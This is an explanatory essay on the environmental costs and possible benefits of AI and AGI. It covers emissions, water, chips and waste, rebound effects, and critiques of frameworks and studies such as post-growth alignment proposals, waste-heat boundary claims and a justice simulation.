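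Whatever the exact figure, it measures the consumption of a whole building, not of an attempt at AGI. Epoch AI points out that companies can use such sites to experiment on, train and deploy models, and that several jobs can run at once.

### Average and marginal emissions

The carbon dioxide from those 8.3 TWh depends on which power stations we count. If a grid gets 60% of its electricity from nuclear and hydroelectric plants, which emit almost nothing in operation, and 40% from gas plants that emit 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, its *average* emissions are 160 grams per kilowatt-hour. But if the nuclear and hydroelectric plants are already producing all they can, the gas plants supply the extra power for a new data centre, so the *marginal* emissions are 400 grams. The data centre would account for 1.3 million tonnes a year using average emissions and 3.3 million using marginal emissions.

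Average emissions are suitable for dividing up a country's existing total, but marginal emissions better show what the pursuit of AGI adds. Marginal emissions are harder to establish because nobody can trace which plant responded to which customer. They can also rise or fall over several years, since a utility that expects new data centres might build a wind farm or keep an old coal plant open.

Technology companies reduce their reported emissions by signing contracts with wind and solar farms. These contracts cover almost half of the sector's electricity use, according to the IEA. A contract lowers emissions if the farm would not have been built without it, but a solar farm cannot supply a data centre at night. Google reports that over one year, the energy per median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 and the carbon by a factor of 44. The carbon counted per unit of energy therefore fell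 by a quarter. Google credits part of its progress to purchases of clean energy.

On-site gas turbines are easier to assess because we know where the power comes from. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States. This would serve only 9 to 20 GW of demand because operators need spare turbines in case some fail. If the turbines are 40% efficient and the data centres run at 70% of full load, as the IEA assumes when it calculates costs, the turbines would emit roughly 28 to 62 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, not counting methane leaks.

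The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that carbon dioxide emissions from all data centres will be about 350 million tonnes in 2035, twice the present level but only about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. *Limits to AI Growth* cites an estimate that other air pollution linked to data centres will cause 1,300 deaths a year in the United States by 2030.

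### Water withdrawn and water consumed

*Withdrawal* is all the water a site takes from a river, an aquifer or the mains. *Consumption* is the part that does not go back, usually because it evaporates. A power station might withdraw 100 litres for cooling and return 98 of them to the river, slightly warmer. A data centre that cools itself by evaporation may withdraw far less but lose most of it.

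People often confuse water withdrawal with water consumption. *Limits to AI Growth* says that the water consumption of Google's data centres rose from 16 billion litres in 2021 to 28 billion in 2023. Google's report gives consumption of 6.1 billion US gallons (about 23 billion litres) for 2023, so the higher figure is probably a withdrawal. If so, consumption rose by about 44% in two years rather than 75%.

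National totals also matter less for water than for carbon dioxide, which does the same damage wherever it is emitted. An amount of water that can be taken harmlessly from a full lake may leave a farm or a town short if it comes from a failing aquifer. Bloomberg News reported in May 2025 that about two-thirds of American data centres built or planned since 2022 were in areas with high water stress. This figure locates the risk but doesn't measure the harm, because a site's effect also depends on its cooling system and on whether it uses drinking water or treated sewage.

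A dispute in Uruguay shows how reducing one environmental impact of a data centre can increase another. Google planned a data centre there that would have used 7.6 million litres of water a day, enough for the household needs of 55,000 people, and the plan became public during a severe drought. After protests, the company changed the design to air cooling. Air cooling usually uses more electricity, which offsets part of the water saving if the extra power comes from a plant that evaporates water. Critics of the revised project pointed instead to its expected 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 86 tonnes of hazardous waste.

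### Chips, minerals and waste

The IEA's totals for data centres exclude the factories that make the chips. *Limits to AI Growth* cites a forecast that TSMC, the leading manufacturer, will use as much electricity as New Zealand by 2030. It also reports that one chip factory can use 37 million litres of ultrapure water a day. Over a year that is 13.5 billion litres, more than half of what all Google's data centres consumed in 2023. But factories treat and return much of their water, and they make chips for phones and cars as well as for AI.

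Chip factories also need helium to cool their machines, and no other gas can replace it. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the conflict of 2026 damaged its plants. Data centres need copper for cables, and the newest designs use gallium in their power equipment. The IEA treats these materials mainly as a supply risk, because a few countries, notably China, produce many of them.

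There is much less evidence on damage from mining. Mining companies sell copper on a world market, so we can rarely connect a polluted river near a mine to a particular data centre. Data centres may also need less copper as designs change. For example, engineers can deliver the same power through cables a quarter of the size if they double the voltage.

Peng Wang and colleagues estimated in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024 that generative AI could produce 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste between 2020 and 2030. The world discarded 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022, and even the high estimate's yearly average is less than 1% of that, although most of the AI waste would come near the end of the decade. The harm depends on what happens to the old servers, and less than a quarter of the world's electronic waste is documented as recycled.

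Greater efficiency can add to this waste. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) lists shorter equipment lifetimes among AI's indirect effects. An operator with a limited power supply has good reason to scrap a working chip when a new one does twice as much computing with the same electricity.

### Why total use rises while each task gets cheaper

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If all of that electricity had gone to the same kinds of task as before, the number of tasks would have had to rise at least fifteenfold. The major providers reported only three times as many active users, so the rest of the increase must come from heavier use by each person, more demanding tasks and training.

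Part of this growth may be a *rebound effect*, in which efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) measures the effect as the share of the expected saving that fails to appear:

rebound = (expected saving − actual saving) / expected saving

If a 5% improvement in efficiency reduces energy use by only 3.5%, the rebound is 30%. At 100%, the improvement saves no energy. Above 100%, energy use rises, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox, after a 19th-century economist who noticed that efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The same paper reviews studies of whole economies that put the rebound at between 30% and 87%, but those studies did not examine AI.

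The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand (*ε*), which measures how strongly use responds to price. If efficiency improves by a factor of *k* and the price falls by the same factor, total energy use changes by a factor of *k*^(*ε* − 1). The table applies this to a tenfold improvement.

| Elasticity | Change in use | Change in energy | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | Falls by 68% | 24% |
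| 0.94 | 8.7 times | Falls by 13% | 86% |
| 1 | 10 times | None | 100% |
| 1.2 | 16 times | Rises by 58% | 165% |

Nobody has measured this elasticity for the energy that AI uses. Except for 1, the values in the table come from studies of ordinary cloud computing reviewed in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026). The highest value dates from 2013, when the market was young, and most of the more recent ones are below 1.

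Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on AI itself in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They studied what businesses pay for tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and found a short-run price elasticity just above 1, meaning that a 1% price cut raises purchases by slightly more than 1%. They nevertheless see "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects". Their preferred estimate compares companies that host the same model, so it includes customers switching to a cheaper host, which doesn't increase total use. The elasticity for the whole market is therefore probably lower.

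A short-run estimate cannot include products that people invent later because AI has become cheap. The same study contains a hint of this longer-run effect. The price of matching the best models of 2023 fell about a thousandfold, but the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, because they mostly chose better models over lower bills. If better models also use more energy per token, this choice creates a rebound that the short-run elasticity misses.

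Other evidence for a full Jevons paradox is weaker. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity above 1 after a simulated 50% price cut, but this result follows from the simulation's assumptions. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a real case, Meta's finding that its electricity use for AI kept rising because efficiency encouraged new uses, but some of those uses would have appeared anyway as the models improved. Efficiency has also limited the growth of the sector's energy use before. Between 2015 and 2022, data centres' workload rose by 340%, while their energy use rose by only 20% to 70%.

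AI's indirect effects on energy use could be as large as its direct ones. The IEA estimates that known applications of AI, such as tuning industrial processes, could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies overcame the obstacles to using them. It also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise global energy demand by 1% to 4% that year, which might cancel the saving.

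For the laboratories' own training runs, the rebound probably cancels nearly all of the electricity savings from more efficient chips, or more than all of them. A laboratory that wants the most capable model it can afford will use a more efficient chip to train a larger model rather than to save electricity. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth factor of 3.3 a year. Leading chips do 30% to 40% more work per watt each year, so the largest site's power demand still grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

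## How are the social and ecological effects assessed together?

A social-ecological-technical framework assesses social and ecological effects together by treating a technology, the society using it and the ecosystems around them as one connected system. For a data centre, this includes asking whether its neighbours run short of water, whether its owner will soon need a second site, and whether its work justifies the damage. These questions can't be answered from its electricity bill.

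### How the framework works

An assessor begins by drawing a boundary around the system. *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (Rakova and Dobbe, 2023) stresses that whoever draws it has power over the result, because the assessment ignores any effect outside it. For example, Google's switch from water to air cooling at its planned data centre in Uruguay is plainly an improvement if the boundary encloses only the local water supply, but if it encloses the national grid, the assessor also has to count the extra electricity.

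A narrow boundary can also leave out what people do with the technology. Rakova and Dobbe point to cloud companies' contracts with oil and gas producers. If an AI system helps a producer find a new oil field, burning that oil may emit far more carbon dioxide than running the servers did. *Expert Assessment* concentrates on such harms, which come more from AI's place in the economy than from its own use of energy and water.

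Next, the assessor maps the feedback loops in a causal loop diagram, where each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. A plus sign on an arrow means the two change in the same direction, and a minus sign means they change in opposite directions. A loop is reinforcing, like interest on savings, if it has an even number of minus signs (including zero), and balancing, like a thermostat, if it has an odd number. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) cautions that the arrows stand for hypotheses and that such diagrams are informal and incomplete.

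The last step is to identify who gains and who pays. *Limits to AI Growth* cites an investigation that found Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook had obtained $800 million in tax breaks for data centres that created 837 permanent jobs, or nearly $1 million per job. In Oregon, Amazon claims that its data centres have added $6.4 billion to the state's output and created over 5,000 jobs, while residents face higher electricity bills. Both may be true, but a single total for Oregon would not show that the gains and the higher bills may fall to different people.

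People harmed by AI may also disagree about how to respond. In *Ecological Costs of AI*, GTDF, a collective that uses generative AI despite the harm it causes, describes Indigenous responses as divided. Some people see AI as another form of extraction, while others think it could support learning and humility.

### One loop from start to finish

*Limits to AI Growth* applies this method to the expansion of AI as a whole. It identifies six barriers: diminishing returns, a shortage of training data, weak returns on investment, a shortage of energy, accountability for environmental damage, and organised resistance. It argues that companies work hard to overcome the limits on performance, data and energy, because these limits hold them back, and leave other people to live with the pollution and social harm.

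The energy shortage follows a pattern that systems researchers call "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix draws attention away from a lasting solution. Suppose a company needs 1,000 MW of power and has 800 MW.

1. The shortfall of 200 MW leads the company to invest in gas turbines.
2. The turbines add 300 MW, and the shortfall disappears.
3. The company now has 100 MW to spare. It plans a larger model and comes to depend on a growing power supply.
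4. Its demand rises to 1,400 MW.
5. The shortfall is now 300 MW, larger than at the start, so the company orders more turbines.

The first two steps form a balancing loop, and all five form a reinforcing loop. The lasting solution would be "frugal AI", which uses less energy. For example, a company that accepted a model needing 750 MW would not have bought any turbines.

The evidence for the first two steps is good, since companies short of electricity do build power plants, but it is thin for the third and fourth, on which the argument depends. The paper cites a study of energy and water use in chip factories to show that extra capacity creates dependence, which is a different subject. Its only evidence that dependence raises demand is the industry's wish to keep scaling. If competition would have pushed demand to 1,400 MW anyway, the turbines did not create that demand. Researchers could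 test this by comparing companies that obtained power early with similar ones that had to wait for it.

The paper runs no simulation, so it cannot show how strong the loop is. It follows the example of the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer simulation of the world's population, industry and resources. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (2025) examines whether a later version of that simulation could represent data centres.

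Since the paper came out, local opponents in the United States have helped to block or delay large data-centre projects. This dates its claim that environmental and social damage did not slow the growth of AI, because nobody held companies accountable for it. The paper also warns of "overshoot and collapse", in which a system destroys what it depends on, as a fishing fleet does when it catches fish faster than they breed. If public resistance slows construction early enough, the overshoot may not happen.

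### Alignment as an economic problem

The "alignment problem" is the difficulty of making AI systems act on human intentions and values. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem is partly economic, because companies that compete for profit and growth will build AI that serves those goals, even where this harms people or the environment. They draw on post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should aim for wellbeing within ecological limits instead of a higher GDP.

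One proposal is to replace optimising with *satisficing*, which means meeting several thresholds at once without maximising any single goal. For example, a government might ask an AI system to choose between two plans. Plan A raises incomes by 5% but takes 130% of the water that the country's rivers can sustainably supply. Plan B raises incomes by 2% and takes 90%. A system that maximises income would choose Plan A, but a satisficing system would have to reject it because higher incomes can't compensate for exceeding the water limit.

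The thresholds would come from the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks a minimum standard for social needs such as health and education. Its outer ring marks the *planetary boundaries*, the limits that keep the Earth safe for human development. There are nine, each for a natural process such as climate change or the freshwater cycle. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity has crossed seven of them.

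They use the Doughnut to picture a future with more AI, in which health, education and access to energy improve, while employment, equality and social cohesion get worse. AI eases the pressure on land but adds to climate change and water use. They call this scenario hypothetical, and it is useful as a checklist rather than a forecast. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026), a review of the research literature, found similar social effects. Studies generally expect AI to improve income and health but worsen equality, social cohesion and employment.

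O'Neill and colleagues also propose resource caps. If a government limits AI to 100 TWh of electricity a year and chips become twice as efficient, companies can do twice as much computing but still use no more than 100 TWh. A cap therefore prevents the rebound effect from raising total energy use. A pollution tax, which they also support, has a less certain effect because it depends on how buyers react to the price. Companies can avoid a national cap, however, by building their data centres abroad. O'Neill and colleagues propose governing AI as a global commons and turning the core AI laboratories into non-profit bodies, which would require far more agreement between governments than exists now.

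Caps make sense as environmental policy even if one rejects the rest of post-growth economics. The claim about AI safety is weaker. O'Neill and colleagues warn that developing AGI in a growth-based economy would train it to pursue exponential growth, perhaps at humanity's expense. But developers do not train language models to maximise GDP, and a company's motives differ from the aims its model learns. A model could also misinterpret a threshold as badly as a target. A more plausible danger is that competition rushes developers through safety tests.

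The paper also contains a new analysis of 417 occupations. In estimates from 2013, the jobs that machines could most easily take over tended to be less satisfying. In estimates from 2023, that pattern weakens or reverses, because language models can do parts of jobs that people find meaningful, such as teaching. These estimates of exposure don't show that teachers will lose their jobs, but they count against the assumption that machines will take over only the work nobody likes.

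### Is AI's waste heat a tenth planetary boundary?

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) propose AI and its waste heat as a tenth planetary boundary. They calculate that the world is 6.5 years from a critical threshold, and that unrestrained AI could cut this to four or five years.

The calculation starts from the Earth's energy imbalance, which is how much more energy the planet absorbs from the sun than it radiates into space. The imbalance is now about 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. Zhu and Zhu estimate that another 1.42 × 10²³ joules would warm the climate by 0.3 °C and so bring global warming to 1.5 °C. At that rate, the energy would take 6.5 years to build up.

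Greenhouse gases cause most of the imbalance, so AI has almost no effect on the 6.5-year countdown. All the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.7 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is 0.008% of the imbalance. To shorten the countdown to five years, AI would have to release an average of 3,700 times that much heat, or roughly ten times the energy humanity now uses.

Zhu and Zhu accept that AI's heat is "currently a minor factor" but expect it to grow "super-exponentially". They give no growth rate, but their argument would require data centres to multiply their energy use by about eight every year for five years, to nearly 40,000 times the 2025 level. The IEA expects their use only to double by 2030, so the growth assumption is wrong by a factor of thousands. A tenth planetary boundary would also add little, because data centres affect the climate mainly through carbon dioxide, which the existing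 climate change boundary already covers.

Zhu and Zhu also exaggerate when they describe the 1.5 °C threshold as the point of "catastrophic, irreversible collapse". The risk of serious damage rises with each fraction of a degree, but there is no good evidence that the global ecosystem collapses at that temperature.

Waste heat would eventually limit growth on Earth, though not soon. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) considers the point at which this heat would bring the planet's surface to the boiling point of water. Based on a simple balance of sunlight and radiated heat, human energy use would have to grow about 23,000-fold to reach that point. The time this takes depends on the assumed growth rate: 340 years at 3% a year, or 105 years at 10%.

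### A simulation of justice

*Artificial General Intelligence and Planetary Justice* (2025) also uses thresholds. In its "justice-first" framework, a use of AGI is acceptable only if it is fair, legitimate and within ecological limits, and efficiency counts only after the use has met these thresholds.

The paper turns this into a simulation. Each run draws three random numbers: AGI's efficiency (*A*), the quality of governance (*H*), and the extent to which costs fall on outsiders (*x*). Two formulas then give the ecological load, *E*, and the fairness, *S*:

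*E* = *A*^1.2 × (1 + 2*x*) × (1 − 0.5*H*)

*S* = *H* × (1 − *x*) / (1 + *e*^(1 − *A*))

Legitimacy is equal to *H*. A run passes if *E* is at most 10, *S* is at least 0.3 and *H* is at least 0.4. The paper reports that about 14% of runs pass, and concludes that just and sustainable outcomes will not arise by themselves.

That conclusion follows from modelling choices. In the first formula, greater efficiency always raises the ecological load, so the simulation cannot test whether efficient AI harms the environment.

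The results also conflict. According to the text, 72% of runs exceed the ecological limit, but a table in the appendix gives 0.2% for the baseline. The formulas support the table. A typical run has an efficiency of 1.35, governance of 0.5 and outside costs of 0.29, which give an ecological load of about 1.7, far below the limit of 10. It fails on fairness instead, because its score is about 0.21 and the threshold is 0.3. By a rough estimate, lowering that threshold to 0.2 would let about half of all runs pass.

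The study is, in its own words, "conceptual and illustrative", and its numbers are not fitted to data. It shows how to include moral limits in an economic model, but the 14% is not the probability that AGI will turn out well.

### The case that AGI would help the environment

The best argument for an environmental benefit is that AGI would need to reduce the world's energy emissions by only 1% to offset the emissions of every data centre. Burning fossil fuels and other energy-related activities emit about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly a hundred times what the IEA projects for all data centres in 2035.

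AGI could plausibly bring large environmental benefits. Clean steel, clean long-distance flight and the storage of summer electricity for winter all still need cheaper technology. Thousands of copies of a machine as capable as a good materials scientist could search for better batteries and solar cells. People would then adopt the results because they were cheaper, without having to make sacrifices for the climate. In conservation, AGI could analyse the satellite images and sound recordings that ecologists have no time to study, and detect illegal logging or a declining bird population early enough for someone to act. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) explores AI as a research method in sustainability science, and *AI and the Net-Zero Journey* (2025) predicts that AI's long-term savings of carbon dioxide will outweigh the initial rise in emissions.

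AI could also save energy that people now waste. Zhu and Zhu (2026) estimate in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that computing the best weather routes for the world's 40,000 largest ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours. They think poor routes waste tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel, which contain thousands of times as much energy. However, they give no source for these figures. Shipping companies also already use weather-routing software, so AI should get credit only for improving on it.

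The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimates that wide use of existing AI applications could avoid about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, or roughly 5% of energy-related emissions. That is four times what the agency expects data centres to emit. But the agency warns that the effect could be marginal if obstacles to adoption, such as missing data and skills, remain.

This estimate covers things that AI can already do, such as running a factory or a building more efficiently, and involves no AGI or scientific breakthroughs. AI has also started to help with discovery. In 2023 Google DeepMind's program GNoME predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals, some of which might be useful in batteries. But someone still has to make each material, test it and find a way to manufacture it cheaply. The claim that AGI would speed up all of these stages is an assumption, because nobody has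 an AGI to test.

O'Neill and colleagues object that the world already has the technology it needs to stop climate change. They say renewable energy is cheaper than fossil fuels and the real obstacles are vested interests, misinformation and economic structures. Their argument is convincing for much of the electricity supply but less so for steel and aviation. Even where new technology would help, better designs would not shorten the wait for new transmission lines.

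Timing matters too, because the emissions come before the savings. Suppose AI adds 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for ten years and then saves 400 million tonnes a year. The savings offset the emissions after 15 years, but the extra gas has been warming the planet all that time, and a glacier that melted in year 12 does not come back. Sterman and Turliuk (2026) write in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that "carbon neutrality does not imply climate neutrality". MIT Sloan reports that they recommend a meaningful carbon price, which would also steer more AI research towards climate solutions.

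### The same tests for both sides

The table shows whether each claim uses measured inputs, whether it compares the outcome with a world without AGI, how it treats uncertainty, and whether any observation could count against it.

| Claim | Inputs | Baseline without AGI | Uncertainty | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New power supply creates more demand (*Limits to AI Growth*) | Real cases, but key links assumed | None | Not quantified | Companies with early access to power expand no faster than those that wait |
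| AGI would be safer in a post-growth economy (O'Neill and colleagues) | Measured trends and a hypothetical scenario | Past GDP growth only | Wide for AI's effects, little for the remedies | Non-profit laboratories prove no more careful than companies |
| AI's heat brings a climate threshold much closer (Zhu and Zhu) | Measured imbalance, no stated AI growth rate | 6.5 years without AI | One rough range | Data centres' heat stays tiny, as it has so far |
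| Just outcomes are rare (*Artificial General Intelligence and Planetary Justice*) | Assumed | None | Random draws from assumed ranges | Nothing yet, because no data correspond to its scores |
| Existing AI could avoid 5% of energy emissions (IEA) | Known applications, but wide adoption assumed | Does not involve AGI | Depends on adoption | Firms that adopt AI cut emissions no faster than similar firms |
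| AGI would save more than it costs | Assumed | Usually none | Rarely stated | Nothing, unless supporters name an amount and a date |

The most serious fault on both sides is the lack of a baseline. If existing AI would avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of emissions in 2035 anyway and AGI raised this to 1.6 billion, only the extra 0.2 billion should be credited to AGI, minus the emissions from building and running it. Critics likewise should not count data centres that companies would have built anyway as an effect of AGI. *Will AI accelerate or delay the race to net-zero emissions?*, by Luers, Koomey and colleagues, calls for researchers to explore scenarios, which would at least require each side to state its baseline.

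O'Neill and colleagues report that over 80% of studies portray AI's effects on the environment as positive, but this doesn't settle whether the overall effect is positive, because most of those studies look at AI applied to one specific problem. For example, a study of energy-saving software in office buildings will usually find that the software reduces energy use there, but it won't show whether the owners spend the savings on flights, which would add emissions elsewhere.

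Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, doubts that any decisive test exists. She classes AGI as a "wicked problem", meaning that the effects of a policy can take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to their cause. This is a fair description of the whole question, but narrower claims can still be proved wrong. For example, a supporter could predict that AI will halve the cost of storing electricity by 2032, faster than the existing trend, while a critic could predict that data centres' emissions will rise every year until then, even as their owners buy more clean power.
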